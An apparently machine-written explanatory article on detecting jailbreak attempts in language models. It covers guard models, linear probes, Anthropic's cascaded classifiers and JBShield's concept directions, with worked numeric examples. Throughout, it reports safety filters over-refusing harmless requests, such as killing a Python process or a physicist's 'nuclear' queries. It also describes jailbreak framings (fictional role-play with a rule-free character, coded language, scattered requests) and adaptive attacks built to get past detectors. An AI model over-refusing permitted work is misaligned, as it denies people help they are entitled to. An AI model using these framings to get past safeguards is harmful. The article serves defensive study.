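# Concept-based and classifier-based detection of jailbreak attempts in language models

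## What a jailbreak detector reads and how it decides

Developers train language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with writing malware. A jailbreak attempt is a prompt, or a whole conversation, written to make a model give help it was trained to refuse. Jailbreak detection is the task of recognising these attempts, whether or not they succeed.

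Safety training does not stop all jailbreaks. Models learn to follow instructions, and their safety training may not cover every way of framing a request, as Kumari points out in *Explained* (2026). Developers therefore often add a detector, which many papers call a guardrail. This is a second system that decides whether to flag a prompt or an exchange. Some detectors are opaque classifiers, which return a score or a label without naming the considerations behind it. A concept-based detector computes its verdict from the presence or strength of named concepts, such as "the text makes a threat".

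### Which prompts count as jailbreak attempts

If a user asks a chatbot to write a text message that will trick people into giving away their bank passwords, the request is openly harmful, and a well-trained model will refuse it. The same request becomes a jailbreak attempt when the user sets it inside fiction and asks the model to answer as a character who has no rules.

Other requests only sound alarming. "How do I kill a Python process?" is about stopping a running computer program. *XSTest* (2023), a collection of test prompts, contains many such harmless questions and reports that Meta's Llama 2 refused to explain how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) describes such prompts as "lexically unsafe but semantically safe," meaning that only the wording looks dangerous.

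Some harmless requests look like jailbreaks, such as an elaborate role-play that ends in a request for a cake recipe. A detector that had only learned to recognise role-play would wrongly flag them. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, deliberately included such requests when they trained a detector. The synthetic prompts in their training data that come without a model's answer include 11,289 harmful and 11,411 harmless requests in adversarial form.

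People do not always agree on which prompts are harmful. Three annotators judged each item in the *WildGuard* test set, and their agreement on prompt harmfulness was 0.55 by Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The researchers chose each label by majority vote, so some of a detector's apparent errors reflect disagreement among people about harm.

Studies also differ in what their detectors are meant to flag. *WildGuard* labels a prompt by its harmfulness, regardless of phrasing. *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) reports a jailbreak only if a prompt activates both a concept for toxic content and one for the pull towards compliance, so it is not meant to flag a plainly harmful request. Accuracy figures from the two kinds of study therefore measure different things.

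### Tokens, layers and activations

Software first splits a language model's input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model passes the tokens through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every token. These vectors are called activations. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) puts the length of one vector at roughly 3,000 to 8,000 numbers in models with seven or eight billion parameters. A prompt of 20 tokens, in a model with 30 layers and 4,000 numbers per vector, would produce 600 vectors, or 2.4 million numbers.

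In most chatbot models, each layer mixes in information only from earlier tokens. In "How do I kill a Python process?", the activations at "kill" cannot reflect "process", but those at the question mark can. Some detectors, including *JBShield*, therefore use only the last token's activations as a summary of the whole prompt.

An attacker can disguise a request by paraphrasing it or obscuring its wording, but the model still has to work out what the request is in order to fulfil it. A detector that reads the model's activations may be able to pick up that internal work even when the text reveals little. Such a detector needs access to the model's internals, which restricts where it can run, as Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak guardrails. The company that operates a model has this access, but a customer who uses the model over the internet does not. Detectors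 that work on text can run anywhere, either on the prompt before it reaches the model or on the answer before it reaches the user.

### Concepts as directions in activation space

No person can read a concept off 4,000 raw numbers, but the linear representation hypothesis suggests how to find one. It holds that neural networks represent concepts as directions in the space of activations. The idea became popular with word vectors, in which the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", as if one direction stood for gender. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates how several directions can apply at once. An input about the Matterhorn would yield an activation vector that lies far along the directions for "peak", "pyramid" and "tallness".

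If a concept has a direction, measuring the concept is simple arithmetic. Researchers run the model on texts that contain the concept and on texts that do not, average the activations of each group, and subtract:

concept direction *v* = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

The detector scores a new activation vector *h* by multiplying each of its numbers by the corresponding number in *v* and adding the products. In an example with only two numbers per vector, *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and *h* = (2, 1) give a score of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. A larger score means more of the concept is present.

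A linear probe is also a weighted sum of activations, but its weights are trained so that the sum predicts a label such as "harmful" as well as possible on a set of examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites each activation vector as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then look for features that match a concept they can name.

All of this depends on how far the linear representation hypothesis holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every concept that a network uses has a linear direction, from a weak version, in which some do. There are counterexamples to the strong version. For instance, the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. The survey lists many cases that support the weak version,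 including several that matter for safety, such as refusal, truthfulness, deception and harmful behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the strong version is almost certainly false for today's language models and that linear directions are a usable approximation for some concepts.

Lee and colleagues also object that nobody can refute the weak version, because a defender can say that any concept that turns out not to be linear was never one of the "some". They propose to state the hypothesis for one model, one layer, one concept and one set of inputs at a time, and to call it true if a linear formula predicts the concept from the activations with an average error below a fixed tolerance. The choice of concept can greatly affect the result. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for whether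 a square held a white or a black stone were right only 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for "my stone" or "your stone" were right 99% of the time.

The survey also distinguishes between a concept being decodable, meaning that a formula can recover it from the activations, and the model using that concept to produce its answer. Papers often merge the two claims. A successful probe shows only that the concept is decodable; to show that the model uses it, researchers have to alter the activations and observe the corresponding change in the output. A detector can work on decodability alone, but a concept that is decodable on one set of inputs may not be decodable on others, and an attacker can supply inputs unlike any in the original set. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that the directions representing concepts shift as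 a dialogue goes on. If so, even ordinary use may take a model outside the conditions under which a direction was fitted.

### What the detector reads, and whether a person can read the decision

A detector's input and the transparency of its verdict are separate matters, so a detector that looks inside the model need not be more transparent than one that looks only at text. Wang and colleagues also treat access to internals and explainability as separate dimensions in their guardrail survey. Combining the two dimensions gives four types of system.

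| | The verdict is a score or label without reasons | A readable rule computes the verdict from named concepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Input: text** | Guard model | Rules over text predicates |
| **Input: activations** | Linear probe for "harmful" | Rules over activation concepts |

A guard model is a separate language model trained or prompted to classify text as safe or unsafe. Given the words of the request for the message about bank passwords, it returns "unsafe". A linear probe takes the activations that the chatbot computes for the same words, calculates a weighted sum of them and returns a score, such as 0.91.

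The systems in the right-hand column work in two steps. The first step evaluates several predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about the input and may carry a probability. Here they might be "the user wants a message written" and "the message asks for personal information". A system of rules over text predicates can ask a language model whether each statement is true of the text, while a system of rules over activation concepts estimates the predicates from the chatbot's activations. In the second step, both kinds of system use a symbolic rule, an explicit formula or program that anyone can check, to turn the predicates into a verdict. The rule might be "flag if both statements are true".

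The detectors in the lower left cell of the grid read activations, but that does not make them interpretable. Rozenfeld and colleagues object that such a detector may raise an alarm for hate speech without indicating which part of the text caused it. A probe's score can also hide what the probe has learned. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, suspected this problem when probes for malicious prompts did poorly on unfamiliar data. They found that simple counts of short word sequences performed comparably to the probes. Controlled experiments with cleaned datasets then showed that the probes had learned trigger words and the typical phrasing of instructions rather than harmfulness.

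Some of what is in the right-hand column can't be inspected either. A reader can see which concepts led to a verdict, but the model that detected them is usually opaque. *GAVEL*, for example, writes its rules as short logical formulas, but uses a trained classifier to decide from the activations whether each concept is present. A reader can see that the system raised an alarm because it found "making a threat", but not why it found that concept. Rules over text have the same limit when a language model answers the yes-or-no questions.

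Some guard models are hard to place in the grid. Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, names a category of harm along with its verdict, and other guard models write out a chain of reasoning first. The guardrail survey counts Llama Guard as explainable. A stricter test would require a detector to show the grounds for its verdict. Naming a category fails this test because it only makes the verdict more specific, and written reasoning passes only if the verdict depends on it. A symbolic rule always passes because the verdict is derived by applying the rule to the predicates.

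### How to measure a detector

Most detectors score each prompt and flag it if the score is above a threshold set by the operator. The table gives invented results for one detector on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70 | 1 | 70% | 1% | 98.6% |
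| 0.5 | 90 | 5 | 90% | 5% | 94.7% |
| 0.2 | 97 | 20 | 97% | 20% | 82.9% |

The true positive rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags. In a test of jailbreak detection, the harmful prompts are the jailbreak attempts. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, which is 90 out of 95 at a threshold of 0.5. Precision also depends on the mix of prompts, and it drops when attacks are much rarer than in this table, where they make up half the prompts. Papers often combine precision and recall into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.92 at the middle threshold.

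A true positive rate is of little use without the false positive rate. *Safe Transformer* (2026) describes a language model with a built-in safety bit, a switch that a classifier sets to safe or unsafe for each prompt. On the *XSTest* prompts, the model refused 99.5% of the unsafe requests but answered only about 32% of the safe ones. It refused the question about killing a Python process, for example. When the researchers fixed the switch in the permissive position, the model answered 95.2% of the safe prompts and refused 39.0% of the unsafe ones.

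Choosing a threshold means deciding which errors to accept. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the benign and low-risk requests that its classifiers block so that they miss fewer dangerous ones. The company made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, than for its previous models, accepting more false alarms.

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots a detector's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Connecting the three points in the table and the curve's two endpoints with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.96. An operator still has to run the detector at one threshold, where two detectors with the same AUROC can perform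 quite differently.

Attack success rate is the share of attacks that obtain harmful help despite the defence. It depends on the model as well as the detector, because an attack succeeds only if the detector lets it through and the model then gives a harmful answer. At the middle threshold, 10 of the 100 harmful prompts pass the detector. If the model refuses six of them, the attack success rate is 4%. Rao and colleagues report that *WildGuard*, used as a filter around a model, cut the rate from 79.8% to 2.4%. Kumari cites a fall from 86% to 4.4% for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen both prompts and answers. These figures apply only to the attacks tested, so the rate must be measured again for adaptive attacks, in which someone designs prompts to get past a particular detector.

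## Classifiers trained on text and on activations

The most direct way to build a detector is to label many texts as safe or unsafe and train a classifier to predict the labels. Developers choose the examples but not the criteria the classifier learns from them. Guard models and linear probes are both trained this way, and a system that Anthropic published in January 2026 combines the two.

### Guard models

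Developers usually build a guard model by fine-tuning an ordinary language model, which means they continue its training on a smaller set of texts, each paired with the correct verdict. Llama Guard, an early example from 2023, uses a list of harm categories that Meta fixed in advance.

*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how developers traditionally make such a classifier. They label thousands of examples by hand according to a written policy, then train the classifier on the labeled examples. The classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and can only infer it from what the flagged texts have in common. If the developers change the policy, they have to retrain the classifier.

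A fixed list of categories also doesn't account for where a text appears. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shieldstral* that content suited to a cybersecurity research tool could do harm on a mental health platform, yet most guard models label it the same way in both places. Their own guard model, Shieldstral, comes from the French company Mistral. The operator gives it the text, a yes-no question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and an instruction about how strict to be.

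Shieldstral's output is a single token, "yes" or "no". Like any language model, it computes a raw number, called a logit, for each token that could come next. Software converts the logits of these two tokens, *z*(yes) and *z*(no), into a score between 0 and 1:

score = e^*z*(yes) / (e^*z*(yes) + e^*z*(no))

If the logits are 3 and 1, the score is 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7) = 0.88. Calvi and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5, so the detector flags a text whenever "yes" has the higher logit.

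The training set has about 54.1 million examples, made up of 45.2 million texts from public datasets, 4.4 million synthetic texts, and 4.5 million examples that include images. The public datasets use incompatible labels, so the researchers rewrote every label as the answer to a yes-no question. They also used a language model to check the labels and dropped the examples where its answer differed.

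Much of this data comes in pairs, in which the same text appears with one question whose answer is "yes" and another whose answer is "no". For instance, a text about a kidnapping is unsafe, but the classifier should answer "no" when asked whether it describes deliberate physical injury. A classifier that had only learned to tell safe texts from unsafe ones would get one question in each pair wrong.

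Calvi and colleagues compared Shieldstral with other guard models on public benchmarks. The table lists average F1 scores from *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* (The Decoder). A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Guard model | Parameters | Operator can change the policy | Average F1 on text |
|---|---|---|---|
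| Shieldstral | 3 billion | Yes | 84.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 20 billion | Yes | 84.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | No | 84.0% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Safety | 4 billion | Yes | 83.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | No | 69.1% |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | Yes | 54.7% |

The benchmarks cover prompts and answers in many languages and include ordinary toxic language, so these averages do not measure jailbreak detection specifically. Mistral ran the comparison itself. Qwen3Guard also has a fixed list of categories and scores within a point of the leaders, so having such a list does not explain Llama Guard 4's low score.

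### Policies supplied at run time

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, accepts a whole written policy along with the text to classify. The model writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies, then gives a verdict. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, which OpenAI prepared with ROOST, a group that promotes open safety tools, recommends that a policy contain instructions, definitions, criteria and a few borderline examples. A policy on fraud might define phishing, prohibit messages that trick people into revealing their bank passwords, and allow advice on how to recognise such messages. The guide suggests that policies be 400 to 600 tokens long.

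OpenAI tested both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the right label under every policy. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives an accuracy of 46.3% for the larger version and 43.6% for the smaller. The general-purpose models from which OpenAI made them scored about 32%. According to the user guide, each additional policy in the prompt lowers accuracy slightly.

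A guard model that follows written policies should also work with policies it was not trained on. To test this, Calvi and colleagues wrote 52 narrow categories of harm, none of them about jailbreaks, separately from those in their training data, and generated contrasting texts for each. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 score of 94.1% and Shieldstral 91.3%. Even a useless detector can have a high F1 score on a test like this. On a similar validation set, a model without safety training always answered "no" and was right on 37.8% of the items. The correct answer was therefore "yes" on the other 62.2%, so a detector that always answered "yes" would have had an F1 score of about 77%. Shieldstral scored 61.1% on that set after training on public data alone and 88.7% in its final form, so most of its ability to follow a new policy came from the synthetic pairs.

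Guard models also do worse on kinds of text their developers did not anticipate. In *SafePro* (2026), a benchmark of harmful instructions for AI agents that do professional work, gpt-oss-safeguard detected 50.5% of the instructions and Qwen3Guard detected 10.9%. The instructions were harmful but were not jailbreak attempts.

Reading a policy and reasoning about it takes time and computing power. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computation in some recent launches. It therefore uses small, fast classifiers to select content for review. The company also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard.

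### Whether a readable policy makes the verdict readable

With a written policy, anyone can check what the guard model is supposed to flag. If the model flags a bank's leaflet about phishing, the bank can point to the clause that allows such advice and show that the verdict is wrong. This is an advantage over a classifier whose policy is recorded only in its training labels.

A guard model processes the policy as more text. Unlike a symbolic rule system, it is not guaranteed to apply the clauses as written. The contrasting pairs show that the policy influences the verdict. Both texts in a pair are unsafe and come with the same question, so a model can only get both right by taking the question into account. The pairs do not show which words in the policy or the text led to the verdict.

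The form of the output also affects how much the operator learns. In *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for policies supplied at run time, the guard model DynaGuard-8B receives a numbered list of rules and answers PASS or FAIL for the whole list, so the operator can't tell from a FAIL which rule the text broke. *AdaGuard* (2026) instead prompts the guard model to evaluate the text against each numbered policy independently. If the policies are narrow enough, the separate answers resemble predicates.

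ROOST and OpenAI recommend asking the model for a short rationale that cites the relevant rules, which they expect to make it reason more carefully. But OpenAI warns that the model's reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the policy it was given. A reviewer could therefore read a fluent rationale based on a rule the operator never wrote.

Guard models can also reach a verdict faster if they don't write out their reasoning. *RealGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that replaces written rationales with updates to its internal vectors, which reduces the number of reasoning tokens by a factor of about 82 to 167. The drawback is that no one can check the model's reasoning by reading it.

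### Training data from written rules

Anthropic uses written rules at an earlier stage, to generate the training data. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. The version for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry but not acquiring restricted chemicals. The permitted categories teach the classifier not to flag ordinary chemistry.

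The researchers then give the constitution to a language model that has not been trained to refuse requests. The model writes prompts covering all the categories, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Other software translates and paraphrases these texts and puts them into the form of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier trains on many versions of the same content. A language model also generates new attacks. Finally, the researchers add harmless texts from outside contractors, which helps limit false alarms.

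They fine-tune two classifiers on this data. The input classifier checks the prompt. The output classifier predicts, after every token the chatbot writes, whether the complete answer will be harmful. If its score crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer.

One high score is enough to end an answer, so in practice the outcome depends on the highest score so far. Training on that maximum from the start can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then affects the classifier's weights. Sharma and colleagues therefore begin by training on each token's score separately and gradually shift to the running maximum over the first three-quarters of training.

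The fall in attack success from 86% to 4.4% that Kumari cites comes from a test on attacks that used techniques absent from the training data. The researchers had set the thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their jailbreak dataset, so the result may overstate the classifiers' effectiveness. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. On 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's chatbot, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. An earlier prototype had refused about 44% of the chatbot's traffic. To reduce refusals, the researchers expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and varied the training texts more.

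Sharma and colleagues observe that a reader can learn the classifiers' intended behaviour from the constitution. Their actual behaviour may differ, because the rules affect the classifiers only through the synthetic training texts and are not part of the input when a classifier judges a prompt.

### Judging the answer together with the prompt

One classifier reads only the prompt, and the other reads only the answer. An answer in coded language may look harmless to a classifier that has not seen the prompt defining the code. A prompt may also scatter a request so widely that the request becomes recognisable only once the model starts to answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could get past the 2025 design in both ways.

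They replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It first judges the prompt alone, then checks the answer together with the prompt, in batches of tokens as the model produces it. This needed no new training method because the existing input classifier already worked well on whole exchanges. In tests, human attackers found about half as many serious vulnerabilities per query as with the older design. The safeguards cost 50% more to run because a larger model now had to read every answer.

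### A linear probe that scores every token

The chatbot computes activations for every token anyway, so a classifier that reuses them saves most of this cost. Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe for the purpose. At token *t*, it joins the activations from all layers into one long vector *h*ₜ and computes a logit:

*z*ₜ = *w* · *h*ₜ + *b*

Here *w* contains one weight for each number in *h*ₜ, and *b* is a constant. The sigmoid function turns the logit into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

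*p*ₜ = σ(*z*ₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*ₜ))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 3 gives 0.95 and a logit of −4 gives 0.02. Shieldstral's score has the same form, since it equals the sigmoid of *z*(yes) − *z*(no).

A single odd token can produce a high logit in a harmless answer, and one flag is enough to stop the answer. The researchers therefore average the logits over a sliding window of the last 16 tokens during training:

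*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose one token has a logit of 8 and the 15 before it have logits of −4. Without smoothing, the probe would put the probability of harm at 0.9997. The mean of the 16 logits is −3.25, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.04. A harmful passage keeps the logits high for many tokens in a row, so it still raises the mean. Once the probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces the window. It gives older tokens steadily less weight, and the software stores only one number instead of the last 16.

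### Why the probe should not learn from a harmless opening

The training data has one label for each exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. This is a problem when a harmful exchange begins harmlessly. For example, two exchanges might have the same prompt and the same first paragraph, a short history of phishing, but one is labelled "harmful" because the answer goes on to write a fraudulent message, while the other is labelled "harmless" because it explains how to recognise such messages.

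Suppose a harmful exchange and a harmless one open with the same harmless paragraph. Activations don't depend on later tokens, so they are identical throughout that paragraph, and the probe must give both exchanges the same probability of harm, *p*, at each token. The standard penalty, binary cross-entropy, is −ln *p* for the harmful exchange and −ln(1 − *p*) for the harmless one, and the sum is smallest at *p* = 0.5. If every token counts equally, training therefore pushes the probe towards a score of 0.5 on the opening paragraph.

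Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each token a weight that grows with its smoothed logit:

*w*ₜ = e^(*z̄*ₜ/τ) / (sum of e^(*z̄*/τ) over all scored tokens in the exchange)

The loss for the exchange is the weighted sum of the penalties at all scored tokens. The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour high logits, and the researchers set it to 1. With a very large τ, all tokens would count equally.

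The following invented example has exchanges with only four scored tokens, of which the first two are the shared opening.

| Label | Smoothed logits | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, and the probe detects it late | −4, −4, 3, 3 | 2.03 | 0.05 |
| Harmful, and the probe misses it | −4, −4, −4, −4 | 4.02 | 4.02 |
| Harmless, and the probe stays low | −4, −4, −4, −4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
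| Harmless, with one false alarm | −4, −4, 3, −4 | 0.78 | 3.04 |

The probe in the first row stays low during the history of phishing and rises when the fraudulent message begins, as an operator would want. With equal weights, its low scores on the opening produce a high loss. With softmax weights, each opening token counts for about 0.05% of the total, and the loss almost disappears. Softmax weights don't reduce the loss for a probe that misses the harm altogether, because its logits are all equally low and each token gets the same weight. They make the loss for a false alarm about four times as large, which suits a system that cannot reverse a decision to stop an answer.

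In the researchers' tests, a probe with neither smoothing nor weighting missed the most attacks. Either technique alone helped, and the two together worked best. A window of about 16 tokens worked better than a much shorter or much longer one.

The probe's labels came from another, larger classifier, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. The written rules therefore influenced the probe only indirectly. They guided the synthetic texts, the larger classifier was trained on those texts, and the probe was trained on that classifier's scores.

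### What a probe costs

For each activation, a linear probe does one multiplication and one addition. Cunningham and colleagues work out the cost for a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B model, to which they attribute 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each:

2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832 operations per token

A separate guard model has to process the text from scratch. It needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so a small model with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many as the probe. This comparison leaves out the computation needed to produce the activations, which is fair as long as the probe runs on the same model that is answering the user. Someone screening text for a model whose internals they can't access would have to run a second model to get activations.

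### The two-stage cascade

A cascade saves money by running a cheap detector on every exchange and an expensive one only on the exchanges that the first flags. The first detector can raise many false alarms because it passes flagged exchanges to the second detector instead of refusing them.

Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two text classifiers. The smaller one screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the larger one. Compared with running the larger classifier on all traffic, the first stage used about 33% as much compute and the second about 10%, so the first stage accounted for about 77% of the cascade's compute. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, although its newer, more efficient second-stage classifier would have reduced compute threefold even without the cascade.

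In the final system, the linear probe takes over the first stage, so that the largest item on the bill almost vanishes. The probe scores every exchange while the model is writing. If the score crosses a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two logits:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Suppose the probe gives an exchange about phishing a logit of 2 and the classifier gives it −3. The final logit is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, or a probability of 0.44, just under 0.5. If the classifier's logit had been −2, the final logit would have been 0.20, or a probability of 0.55.

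The classifier can override the probe's alarms, but it cannot catch harmful exchanges that the probe misses, because exchanges that score below the first threshold never reach it. OpenAI's systems for biology also begin with a filter that takes little compute, but that filter only checks whether the text is about biology. It sends more harmless text to the next stage, and an attacker has to hide the whole subject to get past it. Anthropic's probe has to distinguish harmful exchanges from harmless ones on the same subject at the first stage.

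### Results on stored attacks

Cunningham and colleagues compared these detectors on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They excluded every attacker whose exchanges were in the training data. They set each detector's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and counted an attack as stopped if the detector flagged it at any point.

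With the probe that used all layers, the attack success rate was about 1.4%. The probe did better than the smaller of the two text classifiers and almost as well as the larger one. Probes that used fewer layers let more attacks through. The attack success rate also depends on the chatbot's own refusals and the attackers' skill, so 1.4% does not mean that the probe recognised 98.6% of the attempts.

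However, the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the text classifiers did. Calibrating all the detectors to the same refusal rate on WildChat could not reveal this problem, because most WildChat conversations have nothing to do with science. The probe may flag benign scientific requests because it responds to technical subject matter as well as to harm, though the researchers did not test this.

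Averaging the logits of the probe and the larger text classifier worked better than using either alone or averaging the two text classifiers, even though the probe takes almost no compute. This is apparently because the probe makes different mistakes from the text classifiers. If two detectors each miss 5% of attacks, both will miss only 0.25% if their misses are independent, but still 5% if they miss the same attacks.

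To see which case applied, the researchers ranked the attacks by each detector's score and compared the rankings. The two text classifiers' rankings agreed with each other more than the probe's ranking agreed with the larger classifier's. All three detectors had learned from the same kind of data, so training does not explain the difference. The protected model's activations seem to contain information that a separate text classifier does not detect. The researchers chose the weights for combining the detectors on the test data, which favours every combination over the single detectors, but equal weights worked almost as well for combining the probe and the classifier.

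The cascade of probe and classifier let through fewer of these stored attacks than the text classifier alone, and used about a hundredth of the compute. But the attackers had not designed their prompts with the probe in mind, so these results do not measure how well the cascade would withstand an adaptive attack.

### Refusals on real traffic

Anthropic ran the final system on traffic to its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, in a shadow deployment, where a detector scores real queries without affecting the answers. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second-stage classifier. The complete system flagged 0.05% of queries, which it would have refused in a live deployment.

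Cunningham and colleagues present this as a fall from the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported a year earlier. The two figures measure somewhat different things, since the older one is the increase in refusals over an unguarded model, on a sample of 5,000 conversations, with a classifier that covered only chemical weapons. With a broader constitution like the one behind the 2026 system, the 2025 method refused about 1.74% of traffic, which would make the improvement larger. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the 2025 design for their comparison, it refused only 0.073%.

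| System | Cost relative to the 2025 design | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with linear probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

By this comparison, the final system refuses somewhat fewer queries than the older design and slightly more than the two intermediate ones. Its clearest gain is that it uses less than a fortieth of the compute the exchange classifier needs.

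An average refusal rate over all traffic can also hide higher rates on particular topics. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised the refusal rate more noticeably on chemistry questions than on traffic in general. The Decoder reports that a medical physicist made a similar complaint about the filters on Claude Fable 5, calling the model unusable because his work so often involves the word "nuclear".

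## Detection by concept directions in activation space

Researchers can find a concept direction using only two small groups of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests, whereas Anthropic's probe requires a large set of labelled exchanges and returns a score for harm in general. They name the direction after the difference between the groups, and the name is accurate only if the groups differ in no other way.

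### Extracting a direction from contrasting prompts

Researchers first pair each prompt in one group with a prompt in the other. They run the model on both prompts, take the last token's activations at one layer, and subtract one vector from the other. The three invented pairs below use two numbers per vector instead of thousands.

| Pair | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
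| 1 | (3, 3) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 0) | (1, 4) |
| 3 | (4, 2) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |

The simplest concept direction is the average difference, (2, 2), which becomes (0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length 1. The average difference equals the difference between the two groups' averages, so changing which prompts are paired doesn't change it.

Another choice is the top singular vector. Researchers stack the differences as rows of a matrix and use singular value decomposition, a standard operation in linear algebra, to find the vector *v* of length 1 that maximises

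(*d*₁ · *v*)² + (*d*₂ · *v*)² + (*d*₃ · *v*)²

where *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ are the differences. Here *v* is about (0.63, 0.78). Squaring gives long differences more influence, so *v* lies closer to (1, 4) than the average does. The pairing now matters as well. Matching each harmful prompt with the harmless prompt one row down, and the last with the first, would change *v* to (0.84, 0.54). The formula also can't distinguish *v* from −*v*, so the software has to choose which end counts as harmful.

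To score a new prompt, the detector subtracts the average harmless vector, (2, 1), and measures how closely the result points along *v*. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

A new prompt with activations (3, 4) has a difference of (1, 3), and its similarity to *v* is (0.63 × 1 + 0.78 × 3) / 3.16 = 0.94. The three harmful prompts in the table score 0.98, 0.99 and 0.91, and the harmless ones score 0.11, 0.21 and −0.63, so any threshold between 0.21 and 0.91 separates them. A detector with a threshold of 0.56 flags the new prompt.

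Cosine similarity ignores length, so even a small difference from the average harmless prompt can score high. A prompt with activations (2.1, 1.3) differs from that average by only (0.1, 0.3), but this difference also scores 0.94.

### How JBShield combines two directions

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues presented JBShield at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. They argue that a model usually recognises the harm in a jailbreak attempt, but something else in the prompt leads it to comply. JBShield therefore uses two directions. The "toxic" direction comes from contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones, and the "jailbreak" direction comes from contrasting jailbreak attempts with plainly harmful prompts.

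JBShield first chooses a layer for each direction. At every layer, it computes the average cosine similarity between the activations of prompts paired across the two groups, then picks the layer with the lowest average because the groups look most different there. However, a layer where all prompts differ widely from one another would also have a low average, even if it separated the groups poorly.

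At the chosen layers, JBShield computes each direction as the top singular vector of randomly paired prompts. It then scores a new prompt twice:

toxic score = cos(activations − average harmless activations, toxic direction)

jailbreak score = cos(activations − average harmful activations, jailbreak direction)

JBShield sets a separate threshold for each score, choosing the value that maximizes the true positive rate minus the false positive rate on the calibration prompts. It reports a jailbreak only if both scores reach their thresholds.

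A plain request for a message that tricks people into revealing their bank passwords should test positive for the toxic concept but not the jailbreak concept. The same request inside a role-play should test positive for both. A role-play that ends in a request for a cake recipe should test positive only for the jailbreak concept, so JBShield should not flag it.

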